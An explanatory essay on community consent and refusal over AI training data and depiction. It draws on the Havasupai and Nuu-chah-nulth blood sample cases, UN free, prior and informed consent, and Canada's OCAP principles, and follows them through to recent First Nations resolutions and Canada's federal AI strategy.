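# Community consent and refusal over how AI models represent groups

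## Group consent and the limits of individual consent

Generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound and video on request, are trained on material that people made. Much of it is by or about groups: a people's stories, recordings in a minority language, photographs of disabled people, arguments about a religion. The models then generate descriptions and images of those groups, and sometimes text or speech in the voice of a member. Developers usually do not ask permission beforehand. Where law or research ethics requires them to ask, they ask individuals about data that concerns them. Community consent is the idea that a group as a whole can also agree or decline. The idea is older than generative AI, and a dispute over blood samples in Arizona, settled in 2010, raised most of the difficulties with it.

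### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai Tribe lives at the bottom of the Grand Canyon and had about 650 registered members in 2010. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the Tribe for decades, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes there. Martin recruited a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin thought the Havasupai would probably not be interested in that, but Markow applied almost immediately for a grant to study it among them, and got it, as the Arizona Court of Appeals recounted in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008).

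The researchers did go to the Tribe's government first. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) describes several meetings with the Tribal Council at which, according to later allegations, the researchers mentioned only diabetes research. The Council approved, and the team drew blood from more than 200 people by the court's count, or about 400 according to a medical review, *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The diabetes research soon failed because members' genes varied too little to explain who fell ill. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers, including work on schizophrenia, inbreeding, and ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai's belief that they originated,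 as a people, in the Grand Canyon.

The consent form covered research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is wide enough to include schizophrenia, and the university's ethics board had approved a schizophrenia study. Members say they understood that the blood was for diabetes research. Accounts differ on whether they gave written consent. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, a review of research with American Indian and Alaska Native (AI/AN) communities, reports that every participant signed the form, while *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that the researchers sought no written consent from members. Still, it is hard to see how the form could cover research on prehistoric migration, which is neither a behavioural nor a medical disorder.

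In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Tribe, sat in on a student's defence of a dissertation that used Havasupai samples and asked how the student had obtained the donors' permission. The answer was, in the court's words, "equivocal at best". Two months later the Tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. Two lawsuits followed in 2004, one by the Tribe, which had offered to settle for $50 million, and one by Tilousi and 51 other members. A federal court dismissed the Tribe's claims on behalf of its members. The state appeals court revived both cases in 2008, but it ruled only on whether the plaintiffs had given proper notice of their claims, not on consent. Markow told the press, "I was doing good science." The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* found the question of consent still unresolved after the settlement.

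The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) jointly announced the settlement terms. The Tribe got the blood samples back and a formal apology, members became eligible for scholarships at three state universities, and the two sides agreed to look for outside funding for a clinic and a high school. The 41 remaining individual plaintiffs received $700,000 in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010), or about $17,000 each if they split it evenly.

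The Havasupai Tribe and the individual donors both agreed to diabetes research, but the donors' blood was also used for research that this consent did not cover. The harm also extended beyond the donors. In its first notice of claim, the Tribe complained of an invasion of members' personal privacy and, separately, of "the cultural and religious privacy of the Havasupai Tribe". A paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai, or about where their ancestors came from, concerns members who never gave blood as much as it concerns donors. Those members would have had no say even if every donor had fully understood the migration research and consented to it.

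### Consent, refusal, opting out and withdrawal

Individual consent is permission that a person gives for the use of data about them or made by them. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, describe consent as an opportunity to agree or refuse, free from coercion, and add the usual condition that the person must have the relevant information. Collective consent is permission that a body or process acting for a community gives or withholds on behalf of the whole community, as the Havasupai council did in 1990. Neither kind of consent can replace the other. The council's approval did not oblige any member to give blood, and members who signed consent forms could not consent for the Tribe.

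Refusal is a community's decision not to take part, which can include not being recorded, modelled or imitated. The Navajo Nation refused in 2002 by imposing a moratorium on genetic research. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* (Garrison and Carroll, 2023) attributes the moratorium to doubts about whether such research brought any tangible benefit and to the absence of policies governing it. The Havasupai banishment order was also a refusal, but it came a decade after researchers had taken the blood samples.

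Opting out is weaker than a moratorium, which allows no project on the community's territory. With an opt-out, the collector has already designed the project and includes everyone by default. People who object may remove their own items, but the project continues without them. Website owners opt out with a file called robots.txt, which asks automated collectors to leave a site alone. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the file has no binding legal force.

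Successfully withdrawing permission depends on whether the material is still there to take back. Blood samples can be returned, and Tilousi spoke of carrying them down to the canyon so that the spirits of dead relatives would "no longer be locked in a cooler". But none of the announced terms covered the dissertations and papers.

### Training data and depiction

A generative model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. To train a language model, a program has it predict the next word in a passage of text (strictly, the next fragment of a word), compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction closer. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Image models commonly learn by removing noise that a program has added to pictures. Developers then refine the model with further examples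 and people's ratings of its output. The finished model consists of parameters adjusted slightly in response to each of a vast number of texts or pictures, and contains no library of the texts and pictures themselves.

When a user asks for a story set in a Havasupai village, the model computes each word from its parameters, so the story usually can't be traced to particular writers. Pistilli and Trevelin call this causal complexity. A synthetic voice trained on thousands of recordings may produce something harmful in the manner of a particular speaker, but tying that output to particular recordings is difficult or impossible. Models do memorise some passages, which users can sometimes extract, and *LLM Harms* (2025) treats these as a standing privacy risk. For most output, though, leaving out one contributor would change almost nothing, so it is hard for any one contributor to claim a sentence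 as theirs or to prevent it by withholding their work.

A community can seek control over both training data and depiction. Training data is the text, images, sound or human ratings from which the model learns. Depiction is what the model shows or says about the group, including when it speaks as a member of it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) classifies the corresponding harms separately, listing leaks of personal information from training data under privacy violations and output that demeans social groups under representational harm.

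A community that controls its data does not necessarily control how AI models represent it. Even if a people keeps every recording of its ceremonies off the internet, a model will still describe them, perhaps badly, using travel writing, old ethnographies and strangers' forum posts. A community may also gladly supply recordings for a speech recogniser but object to a chatbot that talks like one of its elders. The same distinction applies in the Havasupai case. Now that the blood samples are back in Supai, nobody can run another study on them. But anyone may still write that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia, because that theory never depended on Havasupai blood. A demand to stop people writing it would face a freedom of expression objection that the demand for the blood did not.

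### Three problems with consent to AI training

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, identify three problems with consent to AI training. They write about individuals, and in much of their argument they judge practice against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and allows a person to withdraw it at any time.

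The *scope problem* concerns what a person can know when giving consent. Often the person knows nothing, because the developer scraped the material (collected it automatically from the web) without notice. Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs this way for a face-recognition tool that police forces adopted. Notice would only partly solve this, because nobody can foresee every use. A voice actor may record for a text-to-speech system and give permission for audiobooks, but the same model can then produce that voice endorsing a politician, giving financial advice or reciting hate speech. Companies can also infer medical facts that people never disclosed. Target, the American retailer, worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases of unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. One was a teenager whose father did not yet know.

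As a developer might point out, a contract can protect the voice actor as long as one company keeps control of the model. The actor can license the voice for audiobooks only and sue if someone breaks the terms. But people whose material a developer scraped have no such contract, and a contract offers little protection once anyone can download the model.

The *temporality problem* is that consent to training has no natural end and no practical way to be reversed. A patient's consent to an operation expires when the operation is over. Data used to train a model continues to influence its output even after the person withdraws consent and the developer deletes the file, unless the developer retrains the model without it. Developers also adapt the model for new purposes, and its output spreads across the web and becomes training data for other models, so each use is further removed from what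 the person agreed to. In 2024 the French data protection authority recommended that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour deletion requests, where this is not disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is realistic, given the cost. They are also cautious about unlearning, which covers methods for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model, because it requires a lot of computation at scale and changing the model cannot retract output already in circulation.

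The *autonomy trap* is the claim that consent, which is supposed to express self-determination, can undermine it. Someone who lets a lender learn from their financial history helps build the system that later marks them down as a risk, and someone who lets a company train on their voice makes possible a double that says things they would never say. This seems the weakest of the three arguments. Many agreements, such as mortgages, narrow a person's later choices, and few people would call consent to them defective for that reason alone. If the AI version is worse, it is probably because the person cannot foresee the restriction or get out of it later, and those are the scope and temporality problems. The voice example is more persuasive than the loan example because the injury is a depiction, which permission to record did not cover.

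Pistilli and Trevelin take up a suggestion by Catherine Flick, who built on work in bioethics by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. Flick treats consent as a waiver of normative expectations instead of an exercise of autonomy. A patient who agrees to surgery, for example, waives the expectation that nobody will cut them open, but only for that operation. Pistilli and Trevelin like this view because it shifts attention from endless individual choices to the boundaries that developers ought to respect anyway. It also helps with groups, although they do not apply it to them. A Havasupai donor can waive the expectation that nobody will study the donor's own genes. It is much less clear that one donor, or even 200, can waive the rest of the Tribe's expectation that a university will not use the Tribe's blood to challenge its account of its origins.

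### What one person's data reveals about others

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) gives a general reason why individual permission misses so much. Viljoen argues that large technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, so that they can predict or change the behaviour of anyone who shares the relevant features. Every act of collection therefore creates a vertical relation between a person and the company, and a horizontal relation between that person and everyone else who shares those features. Data law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation.

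In an example from Viljoen, police photograph the tattoo of a man in custody, Adam, and the image goes into a government database. A company called TattooView AI develops a recognition tool from the database, and an officer using the tool detains Ben, who has the same tattoo, as a suspected gang member. Individual rights would work well enough here, because Adam would probably use a right to keep the picture out, which would protect Ben too. In Viljoen's second version, Adam is a former gang member who regrets it. He voluntarily posts the tattoo on a site for enthusiasts and labels it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members, and TattooView AI buys the site. Ben still ends up in custody, even though Adam has consented and the use is the one he had in mind.

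To generalise, Viljoen distinguishes two populations:

P_collect = {Adam, A1, A2, A3, …}, the people from whom a company collects the data

P_use = {Ben, B1, B2, B3, …}, the people on whom somebody uses it

Individual consent gives each member of P_collect a say over their own entry. Ben's interest is in how the tool interprets the tattoo, and whether the picture came from Adam or A2 makes no difference to that interest. In the Havasupai case, P_collect was the donors, but P_use was the whole Tribe for the papers on migration and inbreeding.

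Individual refusals do little to protect a group. Viljoen observes that a single person's data is close to meaningless in a typical dataset, so the collector loses very little if that person stays out. One person's consent, however, can expose many others. About 270,000 people downloaded the app through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica gathered Facebook data, and the firm obtained the profiles of about 87 million, or some 320 for each person who had consented. Economists would call the effect on everyone else an externality, a side effect that falls on outsiders, like smoke from a factory. Viljoen rejects the comparison because learning about other people is the data company's business, whereas a factory owner would get rid of the smoke if that cost nothing.

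Viljoen proposes democratic institutions that represent and weigh the interests of everyone the data affects. This would not give each group a veto, because the institutions would also have to weigh Adam's wish to expose his old gang, and might have to weigh a stranger's interest in safer streets. The relational account is a strong argument that somebody other than the individual contributor should have a say, but it leaves open whether that should be the group or the general public.

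Writers on group privacy hold that a group can itself suffer a breach of privacy. The idea grew out of practical problems in genetics. United States rules on human research exempt samples that are no longer linked to names. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* argues that this leaves a gap, because a sample without a name may still be labelled as coming from a particular people, and a stigmatising finding will attach to that people. Garrison and Carroll likewise extend privacy from individuals to collectives such as Indigenous peoples.

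Data protection specialists tend to define privacy harm more narrowly. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), a panel of thirteen experts considered how to measure privacy risk in artificial records that imitate real ones. Eleven agreed that the risk of disclosing a person's attributes is meaningful only for people in the original dataset, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else would need "a broader ethical framework". The paper also cites an opposing legal analysis, which argues that inferring information about people outside the data could violate their privacy. That analysis acknowledges that in the United States the idea would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Without some limit, the idea would also cover much of ordinary medicine and social science, which draw conclusions about people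 who were never in the study. Some Indigenous leaders also have reservations. One Tribal leader whom Garrison and Carroll interviewed worried that controlling the flow of information "can actually hurt a whole population of people". Groups may still suffer injury, but these objections suggest that "this reveals something about us" is too broad a ground for a veto, and that a group needs to explain what the revelation does to it or why the decision belonged to the group.

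### The UN Declaration and free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have the most developed answer to that last question, set out in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007). Under Article 19, States are to consult and cooperate in good faith with the peoples concerned, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples a right to keep, control, safeguard and develop their heritage, their traditional knowledge and the forms in which they express their culture, along with the intellectual property in all of these. These include, among other things, genetic resources, oral traditions, literatures, designs, and visual and performing arts. States are to take effective measures, together with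 Indigenous peoples, to protect the exercise of these rights.

Article 31 covers much of what a model could learn from an Indigenous people, but it depends on States to give it effect. Article 19 applies to measures adopted by States, not to a company that scrapes a people's stories. The provisions on depiction are milder still. Article 15 gives peoples a right to have the dignity and diversity of their cultures "appropriately reflected in education and public information", and under Article 16, States should encourage privately owned media to reflect Indigenous diversity, without prejudice to freedom of expression.

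The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples explained the standard in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). *Free* rules out coercion, intimidation and manipulation, and means that a people chooses its own representatives and directs the consultation process. *Prior* means that talks begin while the project is still being designed, early enough for the people to decide in its own way. *Informed* requires accurate information, in a language and form that people understand, about the project's nature, size, pace, scope, reversibility and potential harm. The people may say yes or no, and after a yes, the dialogue continues through implementation and follow-up. The Expert Mechanism also holds that individual members cannot exercise FPIC, because it protects rights that belong to the people as a whole.

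According to Pistilli and Trevelin, nobody can properly describe scope and reversibility for a generative model. A developer who took FPIC seriously would have to tell a community that the range of outputs is unknown and that removal may be impossible. The community could still agree on those terms, but it would be accepting an open-ended risk, and declining would be understandable.

The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind States as a treaty would. It describes itself as "a standard of achievement", and UN News called it "a non-binding text" in *United Nations adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007). The vote was 143 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which all have large Indigenous populations, voted against it. According to the Expert Mechanism, the Declaration creates no new rights, and FPIC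 rests on self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination, which treaties do guarantee. A State that disregards the Declaration may therefore still have obligations under those treaties, though their extent is open to argument.

### Peoples with governments and groups without them

The Havasupai could approve a study, banish a university and go to court because they had a council. Many Tribal Nations in the United States have since added more formal controls over research. Garrison and Carroll describe research laws, review boards and, in some nations, a rule that all data from a study belongs to the Tribe and must be returned to it at the end. The National Institutes of Health normally requires the researchers it funds to deposit genomic data for others to use, but it allows exceptions where Tribal law forbids broad sharing. Such rules are based on Indigenous data sovereignty,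 the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge. The OCAP principles in Canada and the international CARE principles set out this claim. Rules and guidelines can still be inadequate. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 guidelines, found some of them vague on the reuse of data, which was the problem in the Havasupai case, and criticised general promises to protect a community that included no method for doing so.

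Disabled people have no council, and neither do most religious minorities as a whole. They may have no agreed list of members, no territory from which to banish anyone, and no procedure for turning many opinions into one decision. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers them only if they are also Indigenous. Members may also disagree. One blind person may want image generators to learn from many more photographs of blind people so that the pictures improve, while another may not want to take part.

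Groups without a government can still refuse collectively. Ajmani and colleagues, who study people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them, give the example of Reddit's volunteer moderators, who made more than 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's new data relationships with AI developers. The moderators could do this because they controlled access to the forums. People whose photographs and posts are spread across thousands of sites run by others have no comparable control, and anyone who offers to consent for them, whether a charity, a bishop or a citizens' assembly, must first explain where that authority comes from.

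## OCAP and First Nations control of data in Canada

First Nations are the largest of the three Indigenous groups recognised in Canada's constitution, alongside the Inuit and the Métis. They have governments that can act on their members' behalf, and since 1998 they have shared four principles for data about themselves: ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). The principles grew out of health research, where several communities have used them to gain a practical power to refuse, mostly through contracts. So far, the principles have done very little to limit what AI models learn from the open web.

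### The four principles

The First Nations Information Governance Centre describes four principles in *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014). *Ownership* means that a community collectively owns its cultural knowledge and data, as a person owns personal information. *Control* covers every stage of handling data, from collection through use and disclosure to destruction. *Access* means that First Nations can obtain data about themselves no matter who holds it, and decide who else may see it. *Possession* is physical custody of the data. The Centre adds that these descriptions are not definitions and that each First Nation interprets the principles for itself. Bonnie Healy, who worked for the Centre's Alberta counterpart, objected to people applying only some of the four principles, and compared this to leaving East or North out of the Four Directions.

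In practice, though, possession matters most. Ownership, control and access describe what a community is entitled to, and an outsider who disagrees can ignore them. Possession means physically holding the data. A First Nation that keeps files on its own server can refuse a researcher's request without persuading anyone or going to court. If the files are on a university's server, the First Nation has to ask the university for them and may have no legal grounds to sue if it refuses. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, a main reason for creating OCAP was that "no law or concept in Western society" recognises a community's rights in its information. The literature on group privacy does contain such a concept, but it is not much use in court.

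Health Canada, the federal health department, runs a programme that pays for First Nations people's prescriptions, dental care and medical travel. In 2001 it began passing the programme's pharmacy claims to Brogan Inc., a consulting firm that offered the data for sale to drug companies. The department removed details that identified individuals but kept those that identified their communities. It did not tell the Assembly of First Nations, the national organisation of chiefs, until 2007, after it had agreed to extend Brogan's access for another five years. It reasoned that no privacy interest remained once the personal details were gone, and that Brogan could have obtained the data anyway under the Access to Information Act. According to the Centre, the people involved did not realise that First Nations would be interested in the sale. OCAP was three years old when the releases began, but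 Health Canada held the data and did not need First Nations' permission to release it.

### From a survey committee to a trademark

The OCAP principles came out of both a shortage of data and an excess of research. In 1994, the federal government left people living on reserves out of three major population surveys. In 1996, the Assembly of First Nations formed a National Steering Committee to design its own health survey, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History*. First Nations would run this survey themselves. That year, the Assembly also passed a resolution banning the census from First Nations communities, according to Chiefs of Ontario's *Research & Data Management*.

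At a brainstorming session in 1998, committee member Cathryn George suggested the name "OCA", a reference to the Oka Crisis, a 1990 armed standoff over land in Quebec. The committee soon added the P, for possession. Chiefs of Ontario, which represents First Nations in that province, dates OCA to 1997 and the P to 1998. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which some accounts credit with inventing OCAP, is the committee's successor and did not exist as an organisation until 2010. It registered OCAP as a trademark in stages during 2014 and 2015, after finding that researchers and others were distorting the principles. The trademark lets the Centre object to misuse of the name but gives it no rights over anybody's data. The Centre also insists that OCAP belongs to First Nations and not to Indigenous peoples in general. The Inuit took part in the pilot health survey of 1997 but left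 before the next one.

### The Nuu-chah-nulth samples

The Centre also traces OCAP to past abuses by researchers, including the Havasupai case and a very similar one on Vancouver Island. The Nuu-chah-nulth, who live on the island's west coast, have unusually high rates of arthritis and related diseases. Between 1982 and 1985, Richard Ward, a geneticist at the University of British Columbia, collected 883 blood samples from them to study these diseases, with $330,000 from Health Canada. The Nuu-chah-nulth's own newspaper, Ha-Shilth-Sa, broke the story. According to its article *Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved studies in Genetic Anthropology*, the consent form dealt specifically with rheumatic disease and with testing the blood for signs of heredity.

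Ward found no genetic cause and did not report back to the donors. He left for the University of Utah in 1986 and later for Oxford, and took the blood with him. The US Department of Health provided a further $172,000 for work on it, and he began to study ancestry. In 1991 he announced that the Nuu-chah-nulth had been a distinct genetic group for 41,000 to 78,000 years. He also lent samples to other researchers. It is hard to establish how much research came from the blood. The Centre says that Ward published over 200 reports based on it, but in the article the Centre cites (Wiwchar 2004), a donor, Larry Baird, gives that figure for Ward's papers in general. The Centre also says that Ward used the samples to support theories of migration across the Bering Strait, whereas Wiwchar reports that his dates called the usual theory into question. Either way, the donors had given blood to find out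 about arthritis, and Ward used it to study ancestry.

In *Ward Responds*, an article in the newspaper Ha-Shilth-Sa, Ward denied that the samples had got him either of his later jobs, but acknowledged that his arthritis work had helped him get the one in Utah. He also told the newspaper that he would do anything feasible to put matters right, including sending the blood elsewhere, but he died in 2003 before it was sent. Hundreds of vials and nine boxes of documents reached British Columbia in January 2004. By then the Nuu-chah-nulth Tribal Council had voted to set up a research ethics committee to review every proposal involving its people.

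John Armstrong, the family doctor in the village of Ahousaht, hoped that scientists would resume the arthritis research now that the samples were back. But Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Blood taken for research destroyed* reports that Baird took what was left to a hospital for disposal in July 2013. He explained that by Nuu-chah-nulth custom people do not leave this world without all their parts. Whatever the samples might still have shown about arthritis was lost, but the people who bore that loss had made the decision themselves. The committee could not destroy everything, because disposing of blood does not delete the data already taken from it. The newspaper had reported years earlier that researchers around the world were getting data from the samples through GenBank, a genetic database in Maryland.

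The Nuu-chah-nulth case more likely helped to spread the OCAP principles than to inspire them. It became public in September 2000, after the committee's 1998 session, although some committee members may have heard about the blood privately. Of the three abuses that the Centre names as motives, only the Barrow Alcohol Study was certainly public by the time of the session. The Havasupai discovered the reuse of their blood in 2003. The Barrow researchers had studied drinking in the Alaskan town, and in the 1970s they released their findings at a press conference in Philadelphia. The town's bond rating fell.

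In *DNA on loan*, Arbour and Cook (2006) proposed that researchers treat DNA as lent to them for the purpose the donor agreed to. During the pandemic, a team studying COVID-19 among the Nuu-chah-nulth signed agreements under which First Nations controlled the research and could withdraw consent and have their data extracted and returned, according to the COVID-19 Immunity Task Force (2023). The project also had a "Biospecimen Guardian" for the blood. One of the researchers told the newspaper Ha-Shilth-Sa that building trust had made everything take much longer (*Scientists use collaborative research methods in Nuu-chah-nulth COVID study*).

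### Following a request for data

The Centre's 2014 paper describes how the Tui'kn Partnership, a group of five Mi'kmaq First Nations on Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, handles requests for health data. The partners had reorganised their clinics and wanted to know whether people's health had improved, so they needed to identify their members in the province's medical databases. They had a registry of members built, without names, from clinic records and the federal register of people with Indian status. Provincial health card numbers were added so that the registry could be matched with other records. To get the relevant part of the federal register, the partners had to apply under the Access to Information Act.

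Suppose a researcher wants to know how often members of the five communities go into hospital with heart disease. The researcher applies to the registry's data access committee, which reviews every request to use the registry. If the committee refuses, nobody links the registry to the hospital records, and the researcher cannot use it to tell which patients are members. If the committee approves, it directs the linkage. The linked records are then held outside the provincial system, where provincial staff cannot put them to general use, and the researcher may do only what the committee has authorised. Any use the committee approves must also follow the health ministry's rules for the provincial data.

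Even so, the five First Nations did not hold all this data themselves. They hired an insurer, Medavie Blue Cross, and a research unit at Dalhousie University to build the registry, for their expertise. The contract lets any one of the five end the arrangement at any time and have its data removed. This falls short of possession as OCAP describes it, and the partners saw it as a step towards their own data centre. But it gives the First Nations much of the control that possession would, if the steward honours the contract and can return all the data.

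Chiefs of Ontario made a similar agreement with the Institute for Clinical Evaluative Sciences (ICES), a private institute that holds hospital, insurance, cancer and other health records for the province. Its most useful part is the definition of "First Nations Data", which covers any data set that could be used to identify First Nations communities, whoever owns it. A researcher who filters the Ontario Cancer Registry by the postal codes of reserves therefore has to go through the First Nations' access process, even without using a list of members. ICES also agreed to protect the identity of a community as strictly as that of a patient, which Health Canada had not done with Brogan. However, the agreement does not bind the provincial bodies that supply ICES with data. Ontario still owns its health records, and a body such as Cancer Care Ontario could not have made the same promise, because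 freedom-of-information law might force it to disclose data about communities. First Nations could not take over from ICES either, because provincial privacy law at the time allowed only designated organisations to hold such data.

In the First Nations' own health survey, who can refuse access depends on the level of the data. A national body approves the use of national data, regional organisations approve the use of regional data, and nobody may see a single community's data without that First Nation's consent. The round that began in 2002 collected more than 22,600 questionnaires in 238 communities, and the next aimed to reach 30,000 people in 250. Outsiders can now apply for access through the First Nations Data Centre, which the First Nations Information Governance Centre runs. A community that refuses access keeps its own figures private, but it presumably cannot veto the use of national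 totals that already include its members.

### Law, money and staff

No Canadian statute makes OCAP binding in general. Some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, but otherwise the principles depend on agreements and research ethics rules. The policy of Canada's three main research funding agencies describes OCAP but, as the Centre complains, treats it as one consideration among several. Under the policy, researchers are to check with their institutions that applying OCAP is consistent with institutional policy and resolve any conflict before they start, which leaves the university a say in how far the community's rules apply. Baloglu Cengay (2025), in *The First Nations Principles of Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP®)*, attributes calls for "flexibility" in applying the principles to colonial bias. Some of these calls no doubt reflect such bias, but the Tui'kn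 Partnership was itself flexible about possession, and it got a working system sooner than if it had waited for its own data centre.

Federal access law is a harder obstacle to First Nations control of data. In 2014 the department then responsible for Aboriginal affairs held 210 data banks on First Nations. Under the Access to Information Act, the public can generally see federal records, with exceptions for personal information and information that other governments supply in confidence. But at the time, the Act's definition of an Aboriginal government covered only six First Nations with self-government agreements or modern treaties, plus some in British Columbia under a law on education. If any other First Nation sent the federal government a demographic report, it could be released to anyone who requested it. Nova Scotia avoided the problem at the provincial level by recognising the Tui'kn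 communities as governments.

The Centre wanted Parliament to recognise all First Nations governments in the same way. It conceded that this would not have stopped the sale of the pharmacy claims, because pharmacists, not First Nations, had supplied them. To prevent such sales, Parliament would have to exempt data about a First Nation from any source, and an exemption that broad seems hard to defend. The records available under the Act include financial reports. A member who suspects the band council of wasting money may have no other way to get them, and a council with a veto could use it against its own people. The Centre accepts that access law "rightly supports" accountable government.

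Holding its own data also costs a First Nation money, because it needs secure servers, people who can run them, and somebody to read the applications. The First Nations Information Governance Centre depends heavily on federal money for this kind of work. The 2018 budget set aside $2.5 million over three years for designing a national data governance strategy, and the 2021 budget proposed $73.5 million over another three for developing and implementing it, including a network of regional centres. Permanent funding, announced in 2019, goes to the health survey and a separate set of surveys on Indigenous peoples, which together were to receive $13.7 million a year in the long run. Before that, the Centre had stopped following the same people over time in its health survey, partly because it could not count on the money. The federal government pays for much of this work and also holds the data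 First Nations most want to govern. In its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), the Assembly of First Nations complains that the federal budget of November 2025 cut back or ended many First Nations programmes, though a later update restored some health and social spending.

Demand for OCAP training seems healthy. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2026) announced in July that 10,000 people, including federal and provincial employees, had completed its online course. The course costs $500, although First Nations learners can apply to have the fee waived. It may well teach officials and researchers to ask before they use data, but a small community still has to find someone to respond to their requests.

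### Resolution 45/2025 and the federal AI strategy

In August 2025 Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak, National Chief of the Assembly of First Nations (2025), urged governments to apply OCAP when deciding how to design, govern and use AI. The Assembly's chiefs made this a formal position on 3 December, when they adopted Resolution 45/2025, *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Assembly of First Nations, 2025), by consensus. In it they complain that outsiders have profited from First Nations knowledge and data, and that some have used data without authorisation to make products that misrepresent First Nations languages and culture.

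The resolution calls on the Assembly to submit to the federal government a policy with strict regulations in line with OCAP. The regulations should ensure transparency about how any AI is created and operated, guarantee compensation for the use of First Nations data and knowledge, promote responsible sharing, and secure data sovereignty. The chiefs also want the government to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any affected First Nation before using AI to deliver services, particularly benefits and essential services. They want dedicated funding for First Nations-led language technology, on terms consistent with OCAP.

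The resolution's demand for consent applies only to the government's own use of AI. It does not cover a California company that trains a chatbot, although another clause affirms in general terms that First Nations will control what data of theirs others share. Compensation would do little for a community that wants its stories left out of a model altogether. Both compensation and refusal depend on transparency, because a First Nation cannot charge for or object to a use it does not know about. The resolution directs the Assembly's own committees and calls on Canada to act, but it is not a law.

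It also set a deadline of December 2026 for a national First Nations strategy on AI and data. No such strategy seems to have appeared by the start of that month, though the Assembly of First Nations' *On Time Draft Resolutions Package AGA 2026* (2026) included a further draft resolution on protecting First Nations environment, knowledge and data from AI.

The federal government published its AI strategy on 4 June 2026, according to Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer's *Canada's National AI Strategy*. The strategy itself, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, does not mention OCAP. It promises to protect Indigenous cultural expression and to support Indigenous peoples in deciding how to build and use AI in their own settings. It also suggests possible shared training standards for Indigenous data, where OCAP would fit naturally. But the only specific action is to "support and amplify"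 Indigenous-led projects, and the strategy gives no funding amount for this. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* quotes critics who found the whole document "very short on details".

The strategy is much more definite about data in general, which it calls a "strategic national asset". It commits $100 million to linking health data sets and another $100 million to extending a hospital data platform to five more provinces. The data will presumably include First Nations patients' records, but the passages on these projects don't mention First Nations governance or agreements like the one in Ontario. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told the broadcaster CPAC for its *IA et désinformation* that the government had consulted Indigenous leaders and that the strategy includes data sovereignty for everyone. But the strategy's discussion of sovereignty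 is mostly about Canada's independence from foreign technology companies. Moving health records from an American cloud to a Canadian one would serve that aim without giving First Nations possession of their records.

### Text that nobody has to request

If a company wanted to train a diagnostic model on First Nations records at ICES, OCAP would work much as it does for any other study. The company would have to apply, and First Nations could still refuse or set conditions beforehand. The right to withdraw data later would be less effective, because a model retains what it learned from the records after they are removed.

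No one applies for permission to collect text from the web. An automated collector copies pages without giving a committee a chance to consider the request. Outsiders also wrote many of the pages about peoples such as the Mi'kmaq, who never possessed those pages. Under OCAP, a First Nation has a claim to data about it regardless of who holds the data. That scope causes little trouble in the ICES agreement, because the institute can recognise a reserve's postal code and cancer records are confidential anyway. Applied to the web, the same definition would cover a newspaper's investigation of a band council and a memoir by someone who grew up on the reserve. Few people would want any government to decide who may read or learn from those works.

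A narrower rule might cover only material that clearly comes from the community, such as recordings of ceremonies or a language archive. The community has a strong claim to own this material, but it loses possession when somebody puts a recording online. Carmen Jones, who directs research and data management at Chiefs of Ontario, told CPAC about a concern that people use AI to analyse ceremonies others have posted, and may get back a false reinterpretation with invented elements. The chiefs can keep an unpublished recording out of circulation, but a public one may already exist in copies that they cannot find. The Centre also publishes reports from First Nations' own surveys for communities and governments to use, and web crawlers can copy those too.

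Some Indigenous developers have responded by keeping the AI, as well as the data, in their communities. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes a July 2026 gathering in Montreal where participants in a training programme presented a dental care app that stores health data locally and a teaching platform built on cultural knowledge. Both are designed to run within the communities that use them, which restores possession and with it the power to refuse. This has no effect on the models that everyone else uses. Larry Sault, a councillor of the Mississaugas of the Credit First Nation, had those models in mind when he spoke to CPAC. His fourteen-year-old grandchildren are always on their phones, and he worries about whether what they read there is true.

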